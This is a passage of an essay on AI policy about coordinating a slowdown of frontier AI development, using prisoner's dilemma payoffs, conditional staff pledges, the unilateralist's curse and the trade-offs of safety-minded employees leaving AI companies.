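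Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed it as a Cold War tactic. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a safety accord, but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Trump called it "morally binding", so no court can enforce it. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with a speed limit to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement.

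Jakub Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on common limits, which nobody would cross until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a defined milestone. This is close to Wiener's rule that understanding should keep up with performance. Pachocki suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

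perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If p is always 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. But post-training can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would not restrict these gains. Pachocki allows for other measurements. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin.

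Critics see all this as leading companies trying to protect themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush new firms, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to regulate. This is a good objection to rules that require the same paperwork from everyone. It applies less to a ceiling on capabilities, because the leaders would reach it first and smaller rivals could then catch up.

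By early December, what people said about the pace of AI development had changed much more than the pace itself. The publicly known slowdowns were a brief halt in part of OpenAI's training, a delay of unknown length to its largest planned run, and some pausing at Anthropic. OpenAI had also accepted a continuing expense, because its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checks. None of the proposed limits was in force, and METR estimated in November that development at Anthropic was still much faster than in previous years.

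### Why a race punishes lone restraint

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a standard explanation for this, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Not every race is a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented scores for one company in each outcome, where higher is better, both when its leaders think winning is worth the danger and when they don't.

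| What the companies do | Winning is worth the danger | Winning is not worth the danger |
|---|---|---|
| This company races, its rival pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This company pauses, its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, the company should race even if it is sure its rival will pause, so a promise to pause won't hold unless someone can punish whoever breaks it. In the right-hand column, the company would rather pause as long as its rival does, and races only because it fears being left behind, so its leaders need reassurance that the rival will pause more than they need the threat of punishment.

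Warnings can therefore slow a race without making anyone less selfish, by persuading leaders that winning would not be worth the danger. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an article in The New Indian Express, describes a more detailed model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake. The article says that Amodei assumes this situation in his essay and proposes to solve it by denying China chips, but that in the model it ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe.

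Reassurance also requires some way of checking. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. The New Indian Express argues that AI has the same problem, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference. American companies might accept one another's evaluators fairly soon, but it is hard to imagine either government allowing in the other's.

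American companies also face a legal obstacle. Isaac and Conger report that OpenAI and Anthropic feared they would break competition law by agreeing between themselves to slow down.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A conditional pledge removes much of the risk of acting first. Each person promises to act only once a set number of others have made the same promise. American states use this method in an agreement to choose the president by national popular vote, which takes effect only once states with a majority of the electors have joined.

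Suppose that members of the 5,000-person project pledge to stop capabilities work once 1,000 of them have signed. Nobody loses a job before then. When the thousandth person signs, all 1,000 stop, and under the earlier assumptions the project takes about a month longer. The real delay would probably be greater, because the company couldn't replace so many people at once as easily as it replaces one. If it could make up for only a fifth of the lost labour instead of half, the delay would be over seven weeks.

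The pledge should require enough signers to affect the company, but not so many that it never takes effect. A simple count may be the wrong measure, since losing thirty people who decide how a company uses its chips might hurt it more than losing a thousand others. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until the pledge takes effect, so that managers couldn't punish early signers. People may still break their word. Someone who expects the pledge to fall short can sign it for show, and someone whose shares vest next month may back out once enough people have signed.

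OpenAI's staff have shown how powerful a joint threat can be. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within days. Almost everyone had signed, they had one clear demand, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The employees were also defending their shares, which a pledge to stop capabilities work would put at risk. Of these advantages, the signers of the July letter had only a clear demand, and they addressed it to the government instead of their employers.

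### The unilateralist's curse

Joint restraint fails if a single capable group breaks it. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a general version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. They imagined scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must each decide whether to publish the details. If one of them publishes, everyone has the information, even if all the others thought it should stay secret.

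If each of n groups independently has a probability p of going ahead, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of ten groups has a 10 per cent chance of proceeding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If one group drops out, that chance falls to 61 per cent. If all ten become half as likely to proceed, it falls to 40 per cent. An agreement that makes every group somewhat more cautious can therefore lower the chance far more than one group's complete withdrawal.

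The formula assumes that the groups decide independently, but AI companies read the same research, hire each other's staff and copy each other's decisions. If all ten were certain to make the same choice, the chance that any would proceed would be only 10 per cent. The real chance is probably between 10 per cent and the formula's result, though companies' reactions to each other can also raise it, because once one proceeds the rest have more reason to follow.

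The curse can arise even when no one is reckless. If ten honest groups estimate the danger and all make some mistakes, the group that underestimates it most will be the first to build. A developer that finds everyone else holding back should therefore suspect its own judgement. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that developers in this position give weight to what the whole group would decide. But if the group includes only AI companies that are already racing, deferring to the majority means racing too. The group ought to also include the people exposed to the risk, most of whom want AI to be developed more slowly.

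An engineer who refuses to work on AI doesn't normally create this problem, because one person's refusal can't force anyone else to stop. An employee who leaks technical secrets could create it, because nobody can undo a leak.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Some people argue that if an engineer concludes from the evidence that they should leave, others with similar values and the same evidence will tend to reach the same conclusion. On this view, the engineer should ask what would happen if all of them left, which would delay the 5,000-person project far more than one departure would.

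The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended this way of thinking in 1983 and tested it on twenty friends he considered good reasoners. Each had to choose, without talking to the others, whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma played with all of them for money. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Hofstadter expected them to see that they would all reason alike. But fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

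Philosophers disagree about whether a real correlation between people's choices should affect what someone decides. On one view, a decision should depend only on what it causes, and an engineer's private choice doesn't cause a stranger to resign. On the other, people should also consider what they can infer from their own choice about the choices of people like them. A public resignation avoids some of this dispute because it can persuade others.

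Joe Carlsmith replies that the people most determined to race don't reason as he does. If everyone who shared his concerns refused to work at AI companies, the racers would carry on without them, so he can't treat his own refusal as a decision that nobody will build superintelligence. He is right, and the July letter suggests that few people may reason as he does. Only about 4 per cent of staff at the three largest companies had signed it at the time of the count, and even the signers don't reason alike about quitting, since Amodei is one of them.

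The correlation still matters despite Carlsmith's reply, because a group can delay a project even if it can't stop it. Many people also share his reasoning and join frontier companies on the grounds that others will build AI anyway, and together they make those companies much stronger. If he imagines everyone like him leaving, he should compare that with everyone like him joining, including those who misjudge how much good they will do.

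### If only the cautious leave

If safety-minded staff left the frontier companies, as Bengio has asked, the companies would lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision. They could hire replacements, perhaps people who worry less. Remaining colleagues with doubts might have nobody to share them with.

Suppose 500 cautious people leave the 5,000-person project and the company replaces half of the lost labour. Under the earlier assumptions, the project takes about 16 days longer, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.05 percentage points. If losing their influence raises the risk by more than that, their departure does harm overall. A single bad decision to release a model, which they might have prevented, could easily outweigh the benefit of the delay. But if they had little influence, or would do better safety research elsewhere, leaving is worthwhile.

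Staying also sends a signal, because outsiders who see thousands of well-informed people keep their jobs may reasonably conclude that the danger isn't very serious. Employees who stay because they are worried can correct this impression only by saying so, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did after Coxon left.

Losing cautious people does more harm in some jobs than in others. A worried pretraining researcher spends most of the day making models more capable and may have little say in whether the company releases them. A safety researcher who can delay a release is much harder to spare. If people coordinate, capabilities researchers could refuse first while those with real control over safety stay.

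People who stop working on AI could also say what would bring them back, such as reaching the milestone for understanding AI that Pachocki wants developers to define. Berg's group asked biologists to wait only until the hazards had been assessed, which is probably one reason so many were willing to.
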